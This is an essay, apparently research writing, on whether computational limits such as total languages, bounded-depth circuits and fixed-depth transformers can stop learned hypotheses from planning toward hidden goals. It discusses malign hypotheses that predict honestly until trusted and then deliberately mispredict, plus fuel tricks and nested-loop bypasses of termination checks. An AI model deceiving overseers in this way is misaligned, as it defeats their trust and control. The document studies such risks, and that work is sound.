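# Total languages, bounded-depth circuits and fixed-depth transformers as barriers to hidden planning

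## The proposal to limit what a hypothesis can compute

One proposed safeguard for machines that learn to predict is to limit what their hypotheses can compute. Such a machine, called a learner, starts with a set of candidate explanations for its data, known as its hypothesis class. It compares the candidates' predictions with what it has observed, then relies on the best candidate. A candidate may be a program or a neural network with particular numerical settings. The safeguard restricts the class to candidates whose computation stays within some bound, in the hope that none of them can plan toward goals of its own.

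Such a learner chooses among hypotheses by scoring their past predictions. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, pointed out that the winner might be an agent with aims of its own, which he called a daemon. A hypothesis of this sort is malign if it predicts well for a time because that serves its aims, perhaps having realised that only good predictors survive, and mispredicts when that would serve them better. Checking it against more old data does not help, because on old data it agrees with an honest hypothesis. Christiano did not know whether the problem arises in practice, but he was fairly sure that it arises for one idealised learner, and he put it down to "too much compute".

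### The universal prior

That idealised learner uses the universal prior, which dates back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964. A prior is the set of weights a learner gives its hypotheses before it sees any data. Here the hypotheses are all the programs for some fixed computer. A program L bits long gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so every extra bit halves it. To predict what follows 0101, the learner compares the total weight of the programs whose output begins 01010 with the total for 01011. No computer can do this calculation exactly, but theorists value it for a strong guarantee. Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that, however long the data run, a weighted mixture of this kind never accumulates more than a constant amount of extra loss compared with any one predictor in the mixture, and that the constant depends only on that predictor's starting weight.

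A program's weight depends only on its length, so a program can run for longer than the universe has existed without losing any weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) describes the consequences. Suppose the task is to predict what a certain person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning. Each then reads off the keystrokes. The program with the bigger simulation may well be shorter, since the starting state of a universe could take fewer bits to write down than the state of a room. Another program simulates a different universe, one with simple laws, in which life evolved and a civilisation now runs simulations of ours. That program outputs whatever the civilisation writes in some easily specified spot.

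If the inhabitants work out that someone elsewhere consults the universal prior for important decisions, they have a reason to write correct predictions in that spot until the predictions are trusted, and then a false one at a moment that matters to them. The inhabitants come up with this deception themselves, so it doesn't have to be written into the program and adds nothing to its length.

Xu's figures are guesses, but they give a sense of scale. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, fit into a few bytes. With a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output, Xu arrives at about 16 bytes, and allows anything from 10 to 1,000 for a world with goal-directed inhabitants. Xu estimates that the observations leading up to an important decision hold at least a million bytes. Any program that still fits them is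 therefore already long, and including an entire extra world adds relatively little to its length. The inhabitants also have an advantage because they can ignore all the worlds and decisions that do not interest them. Xu estimates this advantage at a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which is equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length.

People dispute whether any of this would happen. The blogger nostalgebraist objected in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that beings inside a computable world cannot compute the universal prior either, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it in the strict sense. Wyeth (2025) came to think, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that it needs a simple world where intelligence evolves fairly early, with a lot of computing power and inhabitants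 who care very much about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses weight as pivotal moments pass without interference. Wyeth guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

In a review beneath Xu's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a reply that is more awkward for the proposal to limit computation. Kosoy denied that unlimited computation is the underlying problem, arguing that a learner is exposed if it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and it can reason well enough to estimate what sorts of civilisation might be simulating it. It need not simulate any of those civilisations' worlds in detail. Kosoy thought it very dangerous to rely on a learner being too weak for such reasoning, since that protection disappears as learners get stronger. If Kosoy is right, almost any practical limit would rule out simulated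 universes, but the limit would also have to rule out compact, abstract planning.

### Programs, circuits and networks

Three kinds of limit are natural to consider. Each restricts only the hypothesis, and the search that finds the hypothesis may use far more computation.

The loosest limit is guaranteed termination. Most programming languages allow a program to loop forever, and no general method can determine in advance which programs will. In a total language every program terminates, so a learner restricted to one never has to handle a hypothesis that runs forever. A hypothesis can still run for an extremely long time before it stops.

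A tighter limit applies to circuits. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, with no loops. Numbers enter along wires, and each gate performs one operation on the numbers that reach it, such as adding two of them or picking the larger. The circuit's size is its total number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how many steps must happen one after another. Bounding depth achieves little without some bound on size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a circuit of exponential size can be shallow and still contain a table of the right answers to every possible input.

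The remaining limit, fixed depth, already applies to ordinary language models. Most of these are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of one. A transformer calculates in stages called layers, each using the results of the layer before. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. Designers fix the number of layers before training, so each pass has the same number whether the question is easy or hard. To produce a second token, the model runs again with the first token added to its input.

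A small game shows how depth and size relate to planning. The first player moves left or right, the opponent makes one of two replies, and the first player then picks one of two final scores. The first player wants a high score and the opponent wants a low one.

| Opening move | Reply | Scores on offer | First player takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 3 or 5 | 5 |
| Left | B | 2 or 4 | 4 |
| Right | A | 6 or 9 | 9 |
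| Right | B | 1 or 2 | 2 |

The opponent will choose reply B after either move, which leaves 4 if the first move was left and 2 if it was right. So left is correct, even though the best score on the board is on the right. Finding this answer takes a lookahead of three moves, where lookahead is the number of future steps whose consequences a planner works out before acting.

A circuit can do the same sum. Four gates each pick the larger of two final scores, all at once. Two gates then pick the smaller of the results for each opening move, and a last gate picks the larger of those. That makes seven gates with a depth of three. One more move of lookahead would make it fifteen gates with a depth of four, so size grows much faster than depth. (A real planner would also have to work out which positions and scores each move leads to, and that costs further gates and further depth.)

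Most planners don't search to the end. They look a little way ahead and then apply a value function, an estimate of how good a situation is. A player whose value function gives left a 4 and right a 2 needs only one comparison to choose correctly. A cruder value function, which averages the final scores that each opening move could lead to, gives left 3.5 and right 4.5, so a player who uses it chooses wrongly. How much a planner can achieve with little lookahead therefore depends on how good its estimates are, and a limit on depth does not directly restrict their quality.

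### Removing hypotheses and discounting them

All three are hard limits that give no weight to a hypothesis outside the bound. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) had earlier proposed a prior that keeps every program but makes longer and slower ones less likely. *The New AI* states his principle that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t.

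*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a variant that gives a program of length L and running time t the weight 2⁻ᴸ/t. Doubling the running time therefore reduces the weight as much as adding one bit of length. Simulating a world for 10¹⁰⁰ steps reduces a program's weight as much as adding about 332 bits, or 42 bytes. The program then has far less weight than a fast program of the same length, but still more than a fast program 50 bytes longer, and in Xu's picture the programs are a million bytes long. Filan and colleagues did prove that if some program computes the data quickly, the share of the weight on much slower programs shrinks toward zero as the data grow. But a malign hypothesis may need only one important prediction before that share becomes small.

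Speed penalties have attracted interest as a defence for trained networks too, and *Open question* was about whether the smallest circuit for a task could be a daemon. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* surveys this work, covering penalties on running time, circuit size and circuit depth. It also reports Paul Colognese's argument that if only the maximum computation is penalised, a model has spare capacity on every input that needs less, and could use it for scheming. A penalty on average computation also discourages extra computation on easy inputs. A hard limit has the same weakness as a penalty on the maximum, because a limit high enough for the hardest question leaves spare capacity on all the others.

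In return, a hard limit excludes any program that exceeds it, however short the program is. In the discussion beneath Wyeth's essay, one commenter proposed a version of Solomonoff's method that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, and observed that the usual guarantee still holds for any good predictor within those bounds. Another replied that our universe takes far too much computation to simulate, so a time limit would usually exclude the true explanation along with the malign ones. The first commenter accepted this because most of science already relies on approximations that need much less computation. The critic still worried that a search through fast programs might find one that makes its own inferences and has goals, and that the guarantee would not stop such a program from waiting arbitrarily long before making a false prediction.

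### Two tests for a limit

That exchange contains the two requirements for any such limit. The first is that it must exclude dangerous planning, which here means the planning a malign hypothesis would need to work out that a false prediction at some moment will advance its goal later, and to recognise that moment when it comes. Excluding simulated universes is not enough if the hypothesis can still plan in this way.

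The second is that the limit must still allow an accurate model of people. Much of the data that predictive systems learn from is human writing, and some of the most valuable things to predict are human judgements, including those that take a long time to form. If a learner's class contains no accurate model of people, the learner selects whichever candidate has the best record, without reporting that an accurate model is missing. That candidate may fail on the cases where people think hardest.

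The two demands conflict because people plan. Someone who thinks the little game through will move left, and a good model of that person has to predict left, in this position and in others new to both of them. The model could search three moves ahead itself, but then the limit must allow a search of that depth. Or it could rely on a value function good enough to make the search unnecessary, but then it is unclear why a malign hypothesis could not do the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a network of limited depth to have difficulty with extensive planning inside a single forward pass, based on conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists believe. That is encouraging for the first test, but an honest model of a person who has spent a week weighing a decision would face the same difficulty.

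## Total languages and what guaranteed termination excludes

A total language guarantees termination by limiting repetition with rules that a compiler can check by reading the program. Such rules inevitably exclude some programs that would have stopped. Whether they exclude planning depends on the kinds of repetition they permit.

### Rules that guarantee termination

One way to guarantee termination is to fix the number of times a loop repeats before it begins. *The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) describes a language called LOOP, which has five instructions. Three of them act on registers, which hold whole numbers of any size, and can copy a number, add 1 to it or reset it to zero. The other two mark the start and end of a loop. The instruction LOOP X repeats the block after it as many times as the number in X when the loop starts, and later changes to X don't affect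 the number of repetitions. A loop over X that adds 1 to X therefore doubles X and stops, whereas it would run forever if the number of repetitions grew with X.

Meyer and Ritchie showed that these programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. The class includes multiplication, powers and the function that gives the xth prime number, and it takes some effort to find a computable function outside it. The standard example is Ackermann's function, which eventually outgrows every function in the class.

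Functional languages need a different rule, because their programs are equations that define functions, and a function repeats work by calling itself. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed three restrictions. Every basic operation must give an answer for every input, so Turner sets 0/0 equal to 0. Programmers may not define a type of data in terms of functions that take that same type as input, since endless loops could return that way. Finally, a function may call itself only on a component of the input it received, such as n when the input was n+1, or one branch when the input was a tree. Data are finite, so the calls must eventually run out of components. (Programmers now usually call the approach by the title of Turner's later paper, *Total Functional Programming*.)

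Turner's language is much more powerful than LOOP because its functions can take other functions as inputs. It can express Ackermann's function, along with every function that can be proved to terminate from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. Turner found that about 80% of the algorithms people normally write already follow the rule, and that many others follow it once their data is represented differently. For example, the fast way to calculate a power halves the exponent at each step, which breaks the rule because half of n isn't a component of n in the required sense. Turner's version first converts the exponent into a list of binary digits, then works through the list one digit at a time, and is just as fast.

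### Searching ahead within the rules

Looking ahead in a game fits these rules without any such adjustment. Two equations are enough to define the value of a position to the player whose turn it is:

```
value 0 position     = estimate position
value (n+1) position = the highest of −(value n next),
                       over every next position one move away
```

The first equation applies the planner's value function when no lookahead remains. The second calculates the value to the opponent of the position after each move, then reverses the sign because what is good for one player is bad for the other. With n set to 3, these equations solve the small game of left and right moves and give the correct move, left.

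The definition is legal because the function, given n+1, calls itself on n. The position also changes, and may become more complicated, but only one input has to shrink. The list of moves is finite, so a program can recurse through it. Turner's rule about basic operations requires an answer even for positions with no legal moves, where there is no highest value to take, so the function can return the estimate there. The estimate and the rules of the game must also be legal programs.

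A program that is guaranteed to terminate can still do a very large amount of work. In a game with 35 moves in every position, roughly the usual figure for chess, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions. At a million positions a second, that takes a second and a half. Looking ten moves ahead means evaluating about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ positions, which takes 87 years at the same speed. Both searches run the same program and differ only in the depth it is given, so any rule that accepts one also accepts the other.

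None of this depends on the game having a board. If the positions are situations in the world and the moves are actions, the equations describe a general planner with a lookahead of n. (Where there is no opponent, the minus sign goes.)

### What the rules exclude

A total language excludes open-ended search. For example, a planner might look one move ahead, then two, then three, until it finds a guaranteed win. If no win exists, that planner never stops. The general form of this operation is called minimalization, which Turner (2006), in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming*, describes as a search for the smallest number at which a given function equals zero. A total language allows this search only with a limit on how far it goes.

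The other loss is an evaluator, a program that takes any program in the language and an input, and returns the result. If a total language contained one, we could number all the language's programs and write another program in it that takes a number n, uses the evaluator to run program n on the input n, and adds 1 to the answer. This new program has a number of its own, say 5,000. Given the input 5,000, it must return its own answer plus 1, which is impossible. In a general language there is no contradiction, because the program never returns an answer. As Turner notes, the same argument shows that any list of always-terminating functions a computer can generate must leave out at least one such function.

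There are partial ways around this. Esolang's wiki page *Category:Total* notes that some cases of self-evaluation escape the usual obstacle. Turner pointed out in 1995 that a more powerful total language can contain the evaluator for a weaker one, and that no similar obstacle prevents people from writing a compiler for a total language in that language.

### Running any program on a limited supply of fuel

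A general technique recovers almost everything else. It runs an arbitrary program one step at a time and counts down from a fixed number, known as the fuel:

```
run 0 state     = no answer
run (k+1) state = the answer, if the program has finished;
                  otherwise run k (step state)
```

Here the state records the program's memory and the point it has reached. Each step takes a finite amount of work and uses up one unit of fuel, so the definition is legal even if the program inside it would run forever. Turner called a version of this a sledgehammer, because a programmer can take any algorithm with a given upper limit on its running time, add the limit as an extra input and count down from it.

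McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, develops the idea as petrol-driven semantics. A run returns either an answer or a report that the fuel ran out. More fuel can turn that report into an answer, but it never changes an answer already given. McBride also describes a user who keeps adding fuel for as long as they are willing to wait, which is much like running an ordinary program and deciding when to give up. A learner that kept refuelling its hypotheses in this way would lose all the protection of a total language.

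A short program can supply an enormous amount of fuel. In LOOP, one loop doubles the number in register Y, and a second loop around it repeats the doubling. If Y starts at 1 and the outer loop runs 87 times, Y ends at 2⁸⁷, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶. A further loop can then use Y as fuel, which at a billion steps a second would last 4.9 billion years, slightly longer than the Earth has existed. Another layer of looping repeats the exponentiation, and five rounds of that, starting from 1, give a number with almost 20,000 digits.

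Meyer and Ritchie proved that the length of a LOOP program and the depth of its nested loops set an upper limit on its running time, but they conceded that the limit has no practical value. They wrote that a program that needs the full time allowed at the seventh level of their scale would, on any input larger than two, run for longer than the Milky Way will exist. A learner also cannot count on identifying the fast programs in advance, because no general procedure can determine whether a program with loops nested more than two deep runs substantially faster than its nesting depth implies.

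### A verifier that guarantees termination

Linux engineers have faced the same problem. eBPF lets people add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an endless loop could freeze the machine. A program called the verifier therefore inspects each addition before it runs. *Rex*, by Jia, Qin and colleagues, explains that the verifier looks for jumps back to earlier instructions and limits how many instructions it will explore. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) reports that the verifier works through loops one repetition at a time, so nested loops of modest size can reach the limit of a million instructions.

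Programmers can get around that limit with a helper function called bpf_loop, which repeats a piece of code a fixed number of times. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) nested calls to this helper in a program that passed the verifier. They let it run for 800 seconds, long enough to disrupt the kernel, and calculated that a more deeply nested version would run for millions of years. Nesting multiplies the repetitions, so three nested loops of a million repetitions each make 10¹⁸. In slides on the problem, Sahu distinguishes the claim that a verified program will always terminate from the claim that it will do so in an insignificant time, and lists helpers that weaken the second claim.

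The kernel case is an imperfect parallel because the helpers are ordinary kernel code that the verifier does not check. Still, the program does terminate in the mathematical sense. The replacement system in *Rex* uses a watchdog timer to stop programs that run too long, instead of trying to prove termination beforehand.

The verifier's tighter limits also exclude useful programs. *Rex* examined 72 revisions in which developers had rewritten safe eBPF programs because the verifier rejected them, and 27 of these involved splitting a program into smaller ones. The designers of one caching system needed only two programs in principle but had to write seven. A limit on hypotheses could similarly exclude honest models of people, and no developer would be there to notice the rejection and rewrite the model.

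### Longer programs and when fuel avoids them

A total language could still offer some protection by making malign hypotheses longer, which would reduce their weight under a prior based on length. A theorem that Manuel Blum proved in 1967 shows that the extra length can be extreme. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), a post on Robert Harper's blog, explains the result. For any total language that can express functions on whole numbers, and any rate of growth, such as 2^(2ⁿ), the language can express some function whose shortest program in it is longer, by that factor, than the shortest program in a general language.

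A program in a total language must include a proof that it terminates. In a general language, the programmer can keep the proof elsewhere or do without it. The post illustrates this with the greatest common divisor, which a short general program can find by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. Starting from 18 and 12, it reaches 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, so the answer is 6. The subtraction doesn't follow the components of either number, so writing it under the strictest rules is awkward and slow.

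In this example, the sum of the two numbers falls at every step, from 30 to 18 to 12 to 6, so the original sum is always enough fuel. More generally, a total version of any program needs an interpreter for the general language, the program itself and a limit on its running time. The interpreter is the same length for every program, so if the limit is short to write, the total version is only slightly longer than the original.

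The functions in Blum's theorem must therefore have running times with no limit that can be described briefly in the total language. If such a limit existed, the fuelled program would be short too, contradicting the theorem. On at least some inputs, these functions take longer than any limit the language can describe briefly. Brief descriptions already reach well beyond 2⁸⁷ steps, so these functions include no computation that a machine doing a billion steps a second could finish in the lifetime of the Earth.

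A learner also needs proof less than a mathematician does, because a hypothesis that is wrong only about inputs that never arise still predicts correctly on those that do. The Collatz procedure halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. When the post appeared in 2014, mathematicians had been trying for decades to prove that repeating this always leads to 1. A total language allows a program that follows the procedure for at most 2⁸⁷ steps without any such proof, and the program gives the same result as the original whenever the original finishes within that limit.

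### The learner lies outside the language

A learner that mixes the predictions of every program in a total language can't be a program in that language. We can measure its loss in bits, so that giving the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 means a loss of one bit, and 1/4 means a loss of two. If the mixture were a program in the language, then another program in the language could run the mixture on the data so far and output whichever bit the mixture gives the lower probability. This second program could build its sequence one bit at a time, by recursion on the length.

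On the contrarian's sequence, the mixture never assigns the next bit a probability above 1/2. It loses at least one bit on every prediction, so after 1,000 predictions it has lost at least 1,000 bits. But the contrarian is one of the programs in the mixture, and it predicts its own sequence perfectly. If it is 300 bits long, its weight is 2⁻³⁰⁰, and by the guarantee for weighted mixtures the mixture can never lose more than 300 bits on that sequence. These results contradict each other, so the mixture is not in the language.

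A computer can still calculate this mixture to any accuracy, which is impossible for the universal prior. All the programs terminate, so the computer can run them in order of length and stop once the remaining ones have too little weight to matter. The learner has to be more powerful than its hypotheses. A version that considers only programs up to some length, each with a fixed amount of fuel, could be written in the language, but the guarantee would then cover only those programs.

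Some people have argued that priors over weaker languages give weaker guarantees for other reasons. *Lambda Calculus Prior*, a forum post, defines a prior over programs in the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express every computable function but has no built-in stream of random bits. The prior draws a random program, giving short ones more weight, and draws another whenever the output runs out. The author expects the learner's loss to stay within a fixed multiple of a good competitor's loss, which is a weaker guarantee than the fixed amount Solomonoff's method achieves. The later draws may introduce new patterns where a hypothesis called for plain random bits, so the learner can't settle on one hypothesis. The author had no proof that the weaker guarantee was the best available.

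A reply beneath the post avoids the difficulty by treating each program as a complete rule for assigning probabilities and mixing those rules according to their weights. The same construction works for a total language, where the mixture's loss exceeds that of any predictor the language can express by at most a constant. With fuel, the language can express any predictor whose running time has a limit that someone can write down. That includes a model of a person who thinks for a week, provided such a limit covers it, so a total language can fairly easily meet the requirement to admit accurate models of people.

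### Which malign hypotheses remain

Malign hypotheses can also be written in a total language. The program that simulates a universe with scheming inhabitants needs the universe's rules, a starting pattern, a number of steps and a place to read the result. An ordinary bounded loop can update a finite grid of cells, and the number of steps can be a generous overestimate. A speed prior would penalise the program for running so long, but under a plain length prior in a total language, the steps add only the few symbols needed to write their number.

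The simulation can also run forever. Turner's language has a separate category, called codata, for infinite sequences in which each item arrives after a finite amount of work. A simulated universe that never ends and delivers a prediction every 10¹⁰⁰ steps can satisfy those rules. The rules exclude a simulation that waits as long as it takes for its inhabitants to write something, because the wait might never end, but they allow it if the wait has a maximum length.

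The rules exclude any hypothesis containing an exact copy of the learner, because the learner's mixture can't be written in the language. This limits what simulated inhabitants could calculate about the predictor they hope to deceive, and nostalgebraist made a similar argument about the universal prior. But the inhabitants could still approximate the mixture by running many short programs with a large supply of fuel, or they could reason in general terms about when a learner comes to trust its best hypothesis. Kosoy was worried about the latter kind of reasoning.

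The language also excludes programs that may search forever and programs whose running time exceeds every limit it can express. A hypothesis that never finishes its search makes no prediction, so it can't mislead anyone. A hypothesis that finishes within a practical time has an equivalent that the language allows, which makes the same predictions and is only slightly longer because it includes a fuel limit. A compact planner with a lookahead of four can use the two equations for game search unchanged.

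## Bounded-depth circuits and search done in parallel

A planner in a total language can look as far ahead as its supply of fuel allows. A circuit's lookahead is fixed, because all its gates are in place before the input arrives. Looking twenty moves ahead requires gates for all twenty. Some searches need an enormous number of gates but very little depth, so a limit on depth alone would not prevent them.

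### Classes of shallow circuits

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the size and depth of the circuits that solve them grow as the input gets longer. A problem is a yes-or-no question about inputs of any length, such as whether a given map has a route between two towns. A single circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. In the classes that matter here, size grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Theorists call this polynomial growth and consider it manageable, unlike exponential growth such as 2ⁿ.

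The weakest class, AC⁰, allows AND, OR and NOT gates and a depth that stays the same however long the input is. Its AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs. These circuits can add two numbers, but mathematicians proved in the 1980s that they cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1, and these make counting easy. NC lets the depth grow as a fixed power of the logarithm of n. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so a depth of (log n)² would be about 400. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and the depth of its circuits is limited only by their size.

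| Class | Depth as the input grows | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | constant, without majority gates | adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | constant, with majority gates | multiplying two numbers |
| NC | a fixed power of log n | finding the shortest route on a map |
| P | any polynomial | working out the output of a given circuit |

Each class contains all those above it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if it lies in NC, and inherently serial if it does not. The paper notes that one forward pass of a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers, falls within TC⁰.

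The definition also requires a simple procedure that can write out the circuit for any input length. Otherwise a designer could spend an exponentially long time looking for a small circuit, and none of that time would count.

### A game tree as a circuit

In the small game of left and right moves, the gates picked the larger or smaller score. In a game that ends in a win or a loss, they become OR and AND gates, because the first player needs at least one winning move (OR) and must still be winning after every reply (AND). A search of d moves is therefore d alternating layers of OR and AND gates above a bottom row that marks each final position as a win or a loss. If every position has b moves, that row has bᵈ entries.

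Size limits this kind of search long before depth does, because each extra move of lookahead adds only one layer but multiplies the bottom row by b. With 35 choices a move, a lookahead of twenty needs twenty layers and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ entries. A limit of twenty layers would allow this search, although nobody could build the circuit. A limit of a trillion entries would cut the lookahead to seven moves, since seven need 64 billion entries and eight need 2.3 trillion.

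(If each gate takes only two inputs, a choice among 35 moves needs six layers, so twenty moves need 120. The depth is still proportional to the lookahead.)

None of the classes in the table excludes short lookahead. A search of exactly four moves has constant depth and a bottom row of b⁴ entries, which is polynomial if b is. The search is therefore in AC⁰ if constant-depth circuits can also apply the rules and evaluate the final positions, or in TC⁰ if the evaluation involves counting.

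An ordinary program can skip much of the tree, since it can drop a move as soon as it finds a reply that refutes it. A circuit's wiring is the same for every position, so it needs gates even for branches that a program would skip. The designer can reduce the number of branches by having the circuit follow only the three most promising moves in each position, which takes about 3.5 billion entries for a lookahead of twenty. Picking out those moves takes extra gates at every level and a good value function, so a size limit restricts a planner far more if its value function is poor.

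### Doubling the lookahead

The tree is also wasteful because different sequences of moves often lead to the same state, and the tree has a separate entry for each sequence. If there are few enough states to list, a table avoids this repetition. If the planner also has no opponent and every action has a predictable result, the table allows a much shallower search, known as path doubling.

The table has a row for each starting state and a column for each destination. An entry is 1 if the destination is reachable from the start within k steps. A destination is reachable within 2k steps if some midpoint is within k steps of the start and the destination is within k steps of that midpoint. To extend the table to 2k steps, the circuit uses one layer of AND gates to test every possible midpoint and one layer of OR gates to combine the results.

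Suppose five rooms, A to E, are in a row with doors between neighbours. The first table covers one step, so it connects A only to B. Combining the table with itself connects A to C through B, and a second round connects A to E through C. Each round adds two layers and doubles the distance, so ten rounds cover 1,024 steps with twenty layers, and twenty rounds cover more than a million steps with forty layers. Lookahead therefore grows exponentially with depth. Researchers have found trained transformers that search graphs in a similar way.

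The method can also find good plans, not just plans that reach the goal. Suppose each step has a weight, and each entry holds the lowest total weight of a journey instead of a 1 or a 0. The circuit then adds the weights of the two halves and keeps the smallest total over all midpoints. For each state one step away, the planner adds the weight of that step to the lowest weight from there to the goal, then chooses the action with the smallest total.

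With S states, each round of the yes-or-no version uses S³ AND gates. For 1,000 states that is a billion gates a round, or ten billion for a lookahead of 1,024 steps. The calculation is a form of matrix multiplication, for which much faster methods exist. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's proof that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows, at best, roughly as S to the power 9/4. For 1,000 states that is about 5.6 million operations, times a constant that could be very large.

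A thousand states would cover very little if each described the world completely, but a planner can use coarser states. A malign hypothesis might have a map with states such as "still under test", "trusted" and "answering a question that matters". This would be the compact, abstract kind of planning that worried Kosoy. If such a map had 1,000 states and was accurate enough, a circuit of moderate size and little depth could use it to plan far ahead.

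### States made of many facts

Path doubling requires a list of every state, which is often impossible. If a state consists of n facts, each true or false, there are 2ⁿ states. Thirty facts give about a billion states and a table with about 10¹⁸ entries.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied planning problems described by lists of facts and actions instead of states. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can take it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. With only one of each, the problem is still NP-hard,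 meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹*, were still working on the exact difficulty of this case.

A problem with a short description can require a very long plan. In one puzzle, the rightmost switch in a row can flip at any time, and any other switch can flip only if its right-hand neighbour is on and everything further right is off. If all the switches start off, turning on only the leftmost takes seven flips with three switches and 1,073,741,823 with thirty.

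Bylander describes a method for deciding whether a plan of at most N steps exists between two states. It tries every state as a midpoint and applies the same test to each half, which is path doubling run in reverse. The recursion is only about log N levels deep, so a billion steps need thirty levels and little memory, but each test has to try up to a billion midpoints.

A circuit could try them all at once. For thirty facts, it would need about sixty layers, with roughly 10²⁷ AND gates in each round. Even for a PSPACE-complete problem, the general method gives a fairly shallow circuit, but the number of gates makes it impractical.

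Bylander also found easier cases. If actions can make facts true but never false, no plan needs more steps than there are facts, though finding one can still be hard. In the blocks world, a standard exercise in rearranging stacks of blocks, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. That plan is easy to find, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard. Bylander deliberately excluded methods that solve most cases and fail on some, though such a method may be enough for a planner in a familiar setting.

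### Planning under chance

Chance causes a different difficulty, even when the planner can list every state. In a Markov decision process, the planner chooses an action in each state, and each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities and rewards. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that computing the best policy is P-complete, whether the process runs for a fixed number of steps, endlessly with discounted rewards, or endlessly with average reward as the measure. But they showed that parallel algorithms can solve all three versions very fast if each action has only one possible outcome.

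Path doubling suggests why certainty matters. In a predictable world, a planner can aim for a chosen midpoint. A circuit can work out the best way to get there and the best way to go on from there at the same time, because neither answer depends on the other. Under chance, no action guarantees a particular midpoint. The best choices in the first half then depend on how good each possible midpoint is, which depends on the second half. The standard method therefore works backwards, valuing every state with one step left, then using those values to work out the values with two steps left, and so on. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, this takes 1,000 stages, while path doubling takes ten rounds. An opponent has much the same effect as chance, because the planner cannot choose the midpoint alone.

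A problem is P-complete if it lies in P and a simple procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. If NC circuits could solve one such problem, they could solve everything in P. So if NC and P are different, no family of polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows as slowly as NC requires can find the best policy for every Markov decision process. This leaves open how well such circuits could do on particular processes, or at finding policies slightly worse than the best.

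Accepting a slightly worse policy can shorten the search a lot. *Solving H-horizon, stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log(H)* gives a method for finding a nearly optimal policy when the problem's rules stay the same at every step. The method takes time proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, H. Discounting can also shorten the search. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the previous step's, the rewards after the hundredth step carry less than 0.003% of the total weight, so a planner could ignore them and lose very little.

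Planning becomes harder again if the planner can see only part of the current state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this version is PSPACE-complete. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) catalogues many more variants, ranging in difficulty from highly parallel classes to exponential space. The difficulty depends on the kind of policy allowed and how the process is represented, so a claim that shallow circuits cannot plan means little until someone specifies both.

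### The unproved gap between NC and P

Most theorists believe that NC and P are different, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues assume it, and acknowledge that their distinction between parallel and serial problems would not hold without this assumption.

Widely held beliefs in this field do sometimes fail. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a basic logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve, and many other results relied on it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted it, which lowered Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95%. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.)

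In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different, settling an algebraic version of the P versus NP question. Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. It also mentions an older result about VP circuits, which only add and multiply. Every VP circuit has an equivalent of polynomial size with a depth of about (log n)², so limiting circuits to that depth excludes nothing in VP. If the same were true of circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates, NC would equal P.

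Mathematicians have also found it very hard to prove that a problem needs many gates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that a proof released in November 2026, about deciding whether every item in a list is different, contained the first lower bound of its kind to grow faster than the length of the list. The bound is only slightly above linear. Proving that a trained network is too small to contain a planner would need much more powerful methods.

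### One circuit of fixed size

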